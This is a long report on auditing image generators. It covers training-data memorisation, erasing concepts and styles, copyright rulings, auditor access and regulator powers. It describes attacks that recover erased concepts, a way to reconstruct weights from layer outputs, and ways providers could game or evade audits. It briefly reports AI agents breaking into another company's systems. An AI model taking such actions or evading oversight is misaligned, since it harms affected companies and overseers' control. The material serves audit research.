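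Regulators can still observe the sites that distribute the add-ons. In the study, 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" variants, and one account had uploaded 975, just under 3% of the total. Nearly half of the accounts had uploaded only one, so a site would need to screen all uploads to remove most of the variants. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce photorealistic children, which suggests that a site can enforce a rule when it actively checks uploads. Their count left out add-ons that people share in private communities, which neither a hosting site's checks nor an inspection of the original model would find.

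## Memorisation studies and court cases: copying and style

Artists and picture agencies complain that image generators can imitate an artist's style and that they contain copies of particular pictures. Both complaints often appear in the same lawsuit, but copyright law treats them differently. It protects a particular painting or photograph and generally leaves other people free to work in the same style. An inspector who finds a feature for a painter's brushwork has therefore not shown that the generator contains a copy of any of the painter's pictures.

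### Style and copying in the EU, the UK and the US

EU copyright protects the way an author expresses something, provided that the expression is the author's own creation. In *Levola Hengelo* (2018), the Court of Justice confirmed that protection does not extend to ideas or methods. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises that court, gave his opinion in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company had brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers that a press publisher's right likewise covers an article's form of expression but not the facts it reports. The opinion does not bind the judges.

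In the leading UK example, Mehdi Norowzian directed a short film in which quick cuts make a dancing man seem to jump between positions, and he sued after a Guinness advertisement used the same technique. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim in 1999 because the advertisement had borrowed a style and a technique, not a substantial part of the film.

US law also excludes ideas and concepts from copyright, but a shared style can help prove that somebody copied a particular picture. In 1987, a New York court held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the city. The judge counted the similar style as evidence, along with similarities in the details of particular buildings.

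None of the three legal systems defines copying with neural networks in mind. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The UK statute includes storing a work electronically in any medium. Under the US statute, a copy is an object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with the help of a machine if necessary. Each definition could cover weights that reliably produce a photograph, but a court has to decide whether it does.

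### How researchers extracted training images

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated 9,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from its training data. They compared these with 12 million training pictures using a copy-detection network. About 1.9% of the generated pictures scored above the level they treated as copying. The full training set was far larger than 12 million, so the true share may have been higher.

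Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They counted a training picture $x$ as extracted if the model produced a picture $\hat x$ with

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2}\le 0.15$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values and each value lies between 0 and 1. If every value is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1 and the picture counts as a copy. The same photograph shifted a little to the left may fail the test, because the formula compares values at the same position.

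The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so a group of nearly identical ones suggested that the caption was overriding the noise. They looked for such groups and compared them with the training data. They found 94 pictures that met the distance test, and their own inspection raised the total to 109. Most had appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

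*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) says early studies showed that Stable Diffusion replicates a non-trivial portion of its training data. That wording does not distinguish between two rates. Somepalli and colleagues measured the share of generated pictures that copied training images, while Carlini and colleagues' result implies that about 0.03% of the training pictures they targeted could be extracted, even though they had chosen the most likely candidates.

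A model's small size doesn't rule out that it contains a particular photograph, though providers sometimes argue that a model is too small to contain its training data. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is less than two bytes for each of two billion training pictures, so the model can't hold them all. But at two bytes per number, the latents of all 109 extracted pictures would fit into 3.6 megabytes, about a thousandth of that space.

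### Signs of memorisation inside the network

Generating 500 pictures per caption is slow, and an inspector with white-box access has quicker ways to find suspicious captions. One uses the two noise estimates that the program makes at each step, with and without the prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure how far apart they are:

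$$M=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(\varnothing))\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $T$ is the number of steps included. For a memorised caption, the difference is unusually large, often from the first step. An inspector can also identify the words responsible by calculating how much $M$ would fall if each word's vector changed slightly.

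*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers an explanation for the large difference. Early in denoising, the network overestimates how much of the training picture is present, and guidance amplifies the error. Runs that start from different noise then converge on the same picture.

Signs of memorisation also appear in cross-attention. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) reports that the attention for memorised pictures tends to concentrate on particular words or symbols in the prompt. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to show which part of a picture the model has copied. At the last denoising step, the copied areas attend much more strongly to the final position in the text than the rest of the picture does. Finding partial copies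 matters legally because copying part of a work can infringe copyright. If a generator puts a photographer's picture of a lamp in front of a new background, a comparison of whole pictures may miss the copy, and the researchers found that existing detection methods performed much worse in such cases.

These signs show that a prompt allows little variation in the output, which can happen without any copying. A request for the French flag, for example, should produce nearly the same picture every time, and no photographer owns that design. After finding a suspicious caption, an inspector still has to generate the picture and compare it with the work in dispute. All these methods start from a prompt, so they can miss a memorised picture if the inspector doesn't have its caption.

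### Whether a memorised picture sits in a few neurons

If a few neurons held a memorised picture, a provider could remove it by switching them off. *Finding NeMo* (2024) tested this idea on Stable Diffusion. Its method, NeMo, searches the cross-attention neurons, through which the text influences the picture. It selects those whose activations for a memorised caption are far outside their normal range, switches them off, and narrows the selection to those that affect the copying.

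Switching off a small number of neurons was often enough to stop verbatim copying, and NeMo took 14.2 seconds on average to find them. In a template copy, the composition stays the same while details vary, as when a model keeps reproducing one catalogue photograph of a sofa with different upholstery. NeMo took longer to find the neurons behind these copies, 43.7 seconds on average, and more had to be switched off to stop the copying. For a few prompts, the memorisation was spread over many neurons in several layers, and switching off a substantial number did not remove it.

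*Finding DoRI* (2025) challenges the assumption that memorisation is local. After pruning, the researchers searched for text vectors that would bring back the memorised pictures, and found that small changes to the original captions' vectors were enough. Working vectors were also scattered widely through the space of possible text vectors. Two vectors that produced the same training picture could lead to very different activations inside the model, and different pruning methods selected different weights as responsible for the same picture.

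The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a caption makes the model produce a photograph through neurons 1 to 4, and another text vector produces the same photograph through neurons 50 to 60. Switching off the first four neurons stops the caption from producing the photograph, which is what NeMo measured. The other vector can still produce it, and the search in *Finding DoRI* was designed to look for such vectors.

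A provider that has switched off the neurons can therefore say that the original caption no longer reproduces the photograph, and an inspector can check this in minutes. The provider has much weaker grounds for saying that the photograph is no longer in the weights. To test this, an inspector should search for other text vectors that reproduce the photograph, then repeat the search after some harmless further training, because such training can bring erased concepts back.

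The search needs a control, because the text vectors it finds may supply the details of the picture, as they may have done for the erased golf ball. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the vectors for one prompt contain more than three times as many numbers as the latent, so a long enough search might find vectors that encode almost any picture. An inspector should run the same search for a photograph taken after the model's training ended. If the model reproduces the new photograph just as easily, its success with the old one is not evidence of memorisation.

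*Finding DoRI* also presents a more robust way to remove a picture. The method alternates between searching for vectors that trigger the copy and training the model until those vectors stop working. It changes the weights without assuming that the picture is stored in one place. A provider that uses this method should also report results from a different kind of search, because the model has already been trained against the first. Retraining the model from scratch without the picture would be the clearest solution, but few providers would pay for that to remove one picture.

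### How to measure a style, and where to look for one

Measures of copying usually depend on where things are in a picture. A measure of style should ignore this, since Van Gogh's brushwork is recognisable in a field or a face. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, achieved this by recording which activations occur together in an image-recognition network:

$$G=FF^{T}$$

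$F$ has one row for each kind of activation and one column for each position in the picture. Multiplying it by its transpose gives $G=FF^\top$, which adds up the positions and discards the layout. Suppose a picture has two positions, and the first row of $F$ responds to blue and the second to curved strokes. Blue curves on the left give $F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and blue curves on the right give $F=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. In both cases, $G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Plain blue on the left and curves of another colour on the right give $G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, which is a different style by this measure.

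Newer measures are trained on examples. For *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained a network on about half a million pictures with style labels to give pictures in the same style similar lists of numbers. An inspector can compare a generated picture with an artist's work by calculating the cosine similarity of their lists.

In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 professional digital artists. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match descriptions, to identify the artist being imitated. CLIP matched 81.0% of the pictures to the right artist, compared with less than 2% expected from guessing. However, CLIP may have relied partly on artists' favourite subjects, such as dragons, rather than their style. An inspector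 can reduce this problem by requesting the same list of subjects in every artist's style.

The same precaution applies to probes inside the network. A probe for an artist's style should be trained on some subjects and tested on others, with pictures by similar artists as a comparison. The experiments already described show that features for styles exist, but the effect of trying to remove a style ranges from very strong to barely noticeable. An edit tied to the artist's name can also leave the style available to anyone who describes the brushwork.

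These edits can remove an artist's style from a model without removing memorised works. A model edited to lose Van Gogh's style still filled in the missing part of *Starry Night*. A provider could also remove every memorised painting by an artist and leave the model able to imitate that artist's style. Style measures are a good way to check a closed service provider's promise not to imitate living artists, but they can't establish whether the model contains a copy of a work.

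### Getty Images v Stability AI

The first English ruling on the question came in a case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI, which developed and marketed Stable Diffusion. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports that Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the UK.

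Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy" by making the model available in the UK. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. Getty did not argue that the finished weights stored its photographs, and according to the technical evidence, the model learned statistical patterns from pictures instead of storing them.

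In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the statute can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a file of weights can qualify. But she held that a model which has never stored or reproduced a copyright work is not an infringing copy. The parties did not dispute what the weights held, so she did not need to weigh evidence that the model could reproduce a particular photograph, and a photographer with such evidence would have a different case.

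Getty had more success on trade marks. Some versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with a recognisable Getty watermark. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge found infringement in limited circumstances and held Stability responsible, rather than the user who wrote the prompt, because the company controlled the training data. A watermark in a generated picture is good evidence that the model was trained on watermarked pictures, but it does little to show that the model memorised any one of them, because the same mark appeared on a great many photographs.

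Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If the High Court's reading stands, the contents of the weights could decide a case. They would matter much less under Getty's reading, which would require a claimant to prove how the company made the model and what it used to make it.

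### The Munich rulings on lyrics and music

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich I Regional Court ruled on ChatGPT, a text system. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under German and EU law.

GEMA used the models' outputs as evidence. It entered simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the lyrics. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that this comparison convinced the court that the models contained the lyrics in a fixed, reproducible form. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court did not need to decide how the network stored them.

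The inference is strong for a long passage of text. Suppose a model that had never seen a 40-word chorus had a one-in-five chance of guessing each next word. It would produce the whole chorus about once in $10^{28}$ attempts. An inspector would still need to confirm that the system wasn't looking the lyrics up online. Inspectors need to be more careful with pictures, because two photographs of the same white mug on a white background can look almost alike even if neither was copied from the other.

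The same chamber reached a similar conclusion about Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that short, open-ended prompts were enough to reconstruct substantial parts of the songs, and the court inferred that the models contained them. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the models to JPEG and MP3 files, which also keep an imperfect version of the original, and heard research on extracting training data.

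Critics reject the comparison between model weights and MP3 files. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that nobody can open a file of weights and read a song in it, but the same is true of an MP3 file without a decoder. IPKat's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* adds that language models store statistical relationships, and warns against treating these as copies of works. Reliability is a more important difference. An MP3 player reproduces the song every time, while a generator may reproduce a work for one prompt in ten or one in a million. The comparison is fair when a short prompt reproduces the work, and gets weaker the more searching it takes to find one that does.

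The Suno judgment also orders the company to stop storing six works as parameters in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). If Suno edited the model to comply, GEMA could try the same prompts again, and the edit would have failed if they still reproduced a song. Failure to reproduce the songs would be weaker evidence that the edit had worked, since the results in *Finding DoRI* suggest that a model can retain a memorised work even after the usual prompt stops producing it. Suno could avoid this difficulty by withdrawing the affected versions or training new ones without the songs. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* notes that the judgment was not yet enforceable when issued. OpenAI has appealed against the earlier ruling, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

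The Munich and London courts disagree less than the results suggest, because the Munich court had evidence about specific works, while the London judge had no evidence that the weights held Getty's works. The Munich court also did not ban training in general. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the Munich court's first judgment allows training under the EU exception for text and data mining, provided that it does not lead to memorisation.

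The Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon. Szpunar also thinks the mining exception generally permits training, but he advises the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

### The US cases against Stability AI and Midjourney

US courts have not decided whether a model is a copy, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). The longest-running case about image generators is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in California. In 2023, the judge dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing derivative work.

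The artists then filed a more detailed complaint, citing research on extracting training pictures and a remark by Stability's then chief executive about compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. In August 2024, the judge allowed their main copyright claims to go ahead. At that stage, a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the judge did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains copies.

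The judge also let trademark claims proceed against Midjourney. These relied partly on a list its chief executive had posted of about 4,700 artists whose styles he said the generator could imitate. In the US, artists may therefore be able to object to the use of their name or recognisable look even where copyright law doesn't protect it. The list is more useful evidence for such a trademark claim than a feature in the network would be.

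Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and their complaint included pictures of Darth Vader, Shrek and other characters that Midjourney's generator had produced. A character is more specific than a style but broader than a single picture. US copyright can protect a distinctive character in new poses and scenes, so the studios don't have to show that Midjourney memorised any particular frame. Tests for near-exact copies might find nothing even in a model that draws Darth Vader perfectly. A test for a concept, such as a probe or a search for features, would be closer to what the studios allege, although the generated pictures already show that the model can draw the characters.

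Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented defendants in the *Andersen* case but reports having no clients as of July 2026.) Their prediction concerns language models, but the same test could apply to images. Deciding what counts as straightforward would be difficult. If a caption produces a photograph in one run out of 500, a user needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of getting it, which a computer program can do much faster than a person.

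Under such a test, internal evidence would mainly help a claimant decide where to look. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports on another California lawsuit, in which Evox Productions, a car photography company, alleges that Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photographs. Generating 500 pictures from each photograph's caption, in 50 steps with guidance, would take five billion runs of the denoiser. Measuring the prompt's effect at the first step, with four seeds per caption, would take 800,000 runs. An expert with the captions and the weights could then generate pictures only for the captions with unusually large effects.

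## Access: what an inspector would need to see

An expert who can read a model's noise estimates can quickly search for memorised photographs, but an ordinary user of a closed service never sees those estimates. Every internal test requires access that a normal account doesn't include, and the provider decides whether to grant it unless the law entitles the inspector to it.

### What each test requires

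The table shows what an inspector must be able to do for each kind of test and whether the test also needs the model as it was before erasure.

| Test | What the inspector has to be able to do | Needs the unedited model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, or attacks prepared in advance | Send prompts and see the pictures with filters off | No |
| Certificate for a neighbourhood of prompts | Read text vectors and feed altered ones to the denoiser | No |
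| Extra noise during denoising | Control the sampler | No |
| Memorisation check on a caption | Read the noise estimates with and without the prompt | No |
| Probe or sparse autoencoder | Read activations, then alter them to confirm the result | No |
| Adaptive search for a prompt or text vector | Calculate gradients through the edited model | For some attacks |
| Completing a half-finished picture | Start the edited model at an intermediate step | Usually |
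| Reactivating features after erasure | Read both models' activations and alter the edited model's | Yes |
| Erasure footprint | Compare both sets of weights | Yes |
| Further harmless training | Fine-tune a copy | No |
| Check on data filtering | Search the training data | No |

Adaptive attacks rely on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input number would change a result, such as how strongly a concept appears in the picture. The P4D attack also needs an unprotected model, because it searches for prompts that make the edited model's noise estimates match the unprotected model's.

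Access is little use if the test software doesn't fit the model. Mansi and colleagues could run the P4D attack on SD-Turbo but not on SDXL-Turbo, because its code is written for one text encoder and SDXL-Turbo has two. An inspector would need the provider's documentation, and probably some help from its engineers, to adapt such tools to a closed model.

### When the original model is missing

Anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the provider of a closed model may refuse to hand over its unedited version, because that version can produce what the edit was meant to prevent.

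Shi and colleagues' feature test derives both its dictionary and the signal it adds from the original model's activations. A provider could prepare both itself and give the inspector only the finished signal. But a useless signal would make any erasure look successful, so the inspector would need to see the same signal work on a model known to have kept the concept.

It is easier to replace the original when the edited model has to complete a half-finished picture. The inspector can take a real photograph of the concept, shrink it to a latent $z_0$ and add noise $\epsilon$:

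$$z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At $a_t=0.25$, the latent contains 0.5 times the photograph and about 0.87 times the noise. The edited model then removes the noise. A latent made from a real photograph may supply more detail than one made by the original model, so this version also needs the control described earlier, a model that never learned the concept.

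Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, presents a test that needs gradients through the edited model but no original. It measures how hard somebody would have to push the model to bring the concept back. At each denoising step $t$, a program adds a correction $u_t$ to the noise estimate, and it searches for the smallest corrections that end in a picture of the concept:

$$\Delta S=\min_u\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t+\lambda\max\big(0,\ \tau-h(x)\big)\Big]$$

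The first term adds up the corrections, where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that applies if the finished picture $x$ has a detector score $h(x)$ below the threshold $\tau$. In the main version, two different detectors must recognise the concept.

In theory, the smallest possible push equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model produces the concept unaided, so a probability of 5% would give a score of 3.0. The practical estimates don't follow this scale. UCE scored 3.9 for nudity, which would mean a probability of 2%, but a separate detector found nudity in 16.4% of 1,500 pictures. RECE scored 224.5, which would mean less than one picture in $10^{97}$, but the detector found nudity in 1.4%.

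Zhu therefore relies only on the order of the scores. In 18 comparisons between two edits of the same concept, the edit with the higher score always leaked less. Eleven of these comparisons were fairly easy to get right because they involved SLD, a run-time method that barely suppressed nudity when the prompts were explicit. A regulator could use the score to rank a provider's edit against published ones, but not to set a pass mark.

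Generating 1,500 pictures with each model gave the same ranking and required no internal access. Zhu's test would be more valuable for edited models that produce the concept too rarely for sampling to detect, but only one of the 18 edited models produced no pictures of it in 1,500 attempts.

### How much access auditors should have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for deeper access. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading systems could mostly only send queries. Casper and colleagues point out that such auditors can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who learns the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can run stronger attacks and retrain a copy of the model to look for dormant abilities.

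The same researchers call for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This access is more useful than the weights for checking a provider's claim about what it removed from its dataset.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because black-box tests show how a system behaves in practice, work whatever the system's design, and require the provider to reveal less. Being able to test any design matters for image generators because OpenAI and Google don't disclose how their current ones work.

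In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far extra queries can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and the number of the audited model's layers it could read. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and a larger auditor improved these estimates much more than reading hidden layers did.

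In a second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Auditors that read the raw score and all the hidden layers averaged about 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

The third task was to detect lies told by language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With full access and the most data, auditors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new types.

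None of these models generated images, but regulators of image generators face similar questions. To estimate how often a service lets through prohibited images, an inspector would probably learn more from additional test requests than from activations, because the rate is an average over outputs. More requests may never show whether an edit removed a concept or taught the model to avoid it, because that depends on the model's internals.

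*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. AL1 provides queries and minimal information about the model. AL2 adds limited internal data, such as text vectors or activations, and AL3 adds gradients, weights and fine-tuning. On this scale, Mansi and colleagues' certificate requires AL2, while adaptive attacks and further training require AL3.

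Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. The longest category they propose is more than 20 working days, but two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An inspector who has to train a sparse autoencoder, plant test concepts and repeat attacks would struggle to finish in a week.

### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

Providers fear that an inspector will copy the weights or learn how the model works. Keeping the file of weights on the provider's computers doesn't fully prevent this. Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs from inside a network could allow an auditor to reconstruct its weights. Suppose a cross-attention layer turns each text vector $c$ into a key $k=Wc$. An inspector who records enough independent vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$, and the matching keys as the columns of $K$, can calculate

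$$W=KC^{-1}$$

To recover the key matrix of a cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from its inputs and outputs, an inspector needs 768 independent text vectors, because each vector has 768 numbers. Each prompt supplies 77 vectors, so about a dozen prompts could be enough. An interface that returned only a probe's score for each picture would reveal far less, but the inspector would have to choose the probe in advance.

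Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to test a model deeply without being given its weights. The provider can give auditors a mock model for developing their software, then run the finished tests on the real one. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the provider's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both common in financial auditing, would add legal protection.

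Working on a company's premises doesn't guarantee an inspector useful access. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the incident, for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

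Inspectors also need to keep some information secret. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), many proposals for secure audits protect only the model's owner, and some require the owner to read and approve all the audit code. A provider that saw a regulator's test prompts during such a review could train its model to refuse little beyond those prompts.

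A secure enclave is a part of a computer's hardware that hides programs and data even from the people operating the machine, so it could protect both the provider and the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider brings its model, the evaluator brings its tests, and neither sees the other's code. The enclave lets hidden code use only functions that can't send data out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports on a working version by the non-profit OpenMined, in which researchers brought their own confidential datasets.

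*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) rates this kind of hardware as the most promising technical option, but leaves open whether it can handle models with billions of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser has only 860 million weights. FLUX.2 would be harder, since the part that interprets prompts has 24 billion.

Some of these tests need little computing time. At 25 minutes per concept, certifying all 23 of Mansi and colleagues' concepts for one edit would take less than ten hours on a single processor. Skilled staff are scarcer, both at regulators and at providers, which have to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that providers appoint a liaison and that both sides follow standard terms instead of negotiating each visit. EU and UK law both allow regulators to hire outside experts.

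### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's new enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The main investigative powers are in Article 75a of the EU AI Act. The office can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or require it by binding decision. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and question staff. It can also appoint independent experts and order companies to retain data and to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems".

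These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and, according to recital 32 of the European Union's amending regulation, systems built into very large online platforms. The second group would include Grok on X.

Article 75a doesn't mention weights or activations. A file of weights is data on a medium, so the power to examine and copy data seems to cover it during an inspection. If the file is on a server outside the EU, the office would have to rely on its power to order access. A provider might offer an ordinary account and argue that this is access to its "system". The office would have a strong reply, because the ban on intimate deepfakes refers to a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities", and nobody can examine a system's training or architecture through an account. It is less certain whether an order for access also lets inspectors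 alter activations or fine-tune a copy.

Among the AI Act's older provisions, Article 74 gives authorities access to training data and source code, but only for high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary image generators. Authorities can get the source code only when other checks have proved insufficient. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This is the clearest basis for testing a model's internals, though neither article mentions weights. The Commission can use Article 92 when a provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks.

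The remaining new provisions, Articles 75b to 75d, mostly concern what follows from an investigation. The powers listed in recital 33 include making a company's commitments binding and imposing fines and periodic penalties. Recital 32 limits how the Commission can reuse evidence. If the Commission obtained Grok's weights in its case under the Digital Services Act, it could use them to enforce the AI Act only with the company's agreement.

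By 5 December 2026, the Commission had not announced an inspection of any image generator's weights under these powers. The ban on intimate deepfakes had applied for only three days. Recital 29 calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but does not specify how many.

### What Ofcom can demand

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information a company has to generate for the purpose. Ofcom can also require remote access to watch a service's algorithms operate and see tests run in real time. It can inspect premises, carry out audits and commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company has to pay.

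The Act doesn't name weights or activations either, but its wording on tests suits an internal inspection better than Article 75a's does. Ofcom could, for example, require a company to run a probe on its image generator while Ofcom's staff watched. The company's engineers would control the computer, so Ofcom would still need proof that they had loaded the right model.

Ofcom is limited mainly by the range of services it regulates, which excludes much of what a standalone generator makes for one person in private. It used its information powers in the Grok investigation, but it has not mentioned examining weights in its published updates.

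### Checking that the inspected model is the deployed one

An inspection is of little use if the provider shows inspectors one model and runs another, which can happen without any intent to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems outside evaluators have met, including updates that invalidated earlier results and providers that switched to weaker models when their computers were overloaded.

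The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash of the weights. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If the inspector records the hash, anyone with the file can later check whether it is the one the inspector tested. The record should also include hashes of the text encoder, the filters, the settings and any add-ons, because an add-on such as a LoRA can change what a service produces without changing the base model's hash.

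A hash identifies a file but doesn't show which file a server is using. A provider may store the deployed weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the hash even though the pictures stay almost the same. The inspector should therefore test and hash the version the provider deploys.

Hardware attestation connects the hash to a running machine. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, both signed with a secret key. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old answer. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses attestation to tie an audit to particular code. If part of the code is secret, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests having a publicly known AI model check it during attestation, though this gives only a "soft guarantee".

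*Agentic Witnessing* notes that attackers can extract secrets from attestation hardware by measuring its timing or power use, and someone who stole the signing key could forge an attestation. Even a genuine attestation from one machine doesn't show that users' requests go to that machine.

The inspector can check that the inspected copy matches the live service by comparing their outputs. Given the same prompt, seed and settings, the two should produce identical pictures, apart from small rounding differences. Goyal and colleagues found that predictions alone could not expose swapped answers, but their auditors had no copy of the model and so could not know the right answer.

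The checks have to look like ordinary requests and come at unpredictable times. If a provider sent 5% of requests to a different model, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them ($1-0.95^{59}$). If the service hides its seeds, the inspector can generate a few hundred pictures with each version and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. A classifier that does much better than guessing would be evidence that the versions differ, although filters or rewritten prompts could also explain the result.

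OpenAI's image generator went from version 2.5 to 2.6 between September and early December 2026, so an inspector's findings can soon be out of date. The inspector should retest the whole service after a new filter is added, and repeat the internal tests after any further training, because harmless training can bring back an erased concept. The AI Office could ask a provider to report each change of hash as part of a binding commitment. It could also order the provider to keep the old weights, so that an inspector can still examine the version behind an earlier complaint.

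## What standard of proof internal evidence could meet

An inspector who has tested the right model still has to persuade others that the result is sound. A finding strong enough to justify more questions from a regulator can be far too weak to persuade a jury.

### One finding, five uses

Suppose a provider says it has erased nudity from its image generator, and an inspector finds features in the network that still produce nudity when activated. The table shows who would have to prove what if somebody relied on that finding.

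| Use | Who has to do the persuading | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for an investigation | The inspector | A good enough reason to look further |
| Provider's compliance file | The provider | Evidence that the safeguards demonstrably work, under the EU ban |
| Administrative fine | The authority | Convincing proof of a breach |
| Civil case | The claimant | More likely than not, in the US and England |
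| Criminal case | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |

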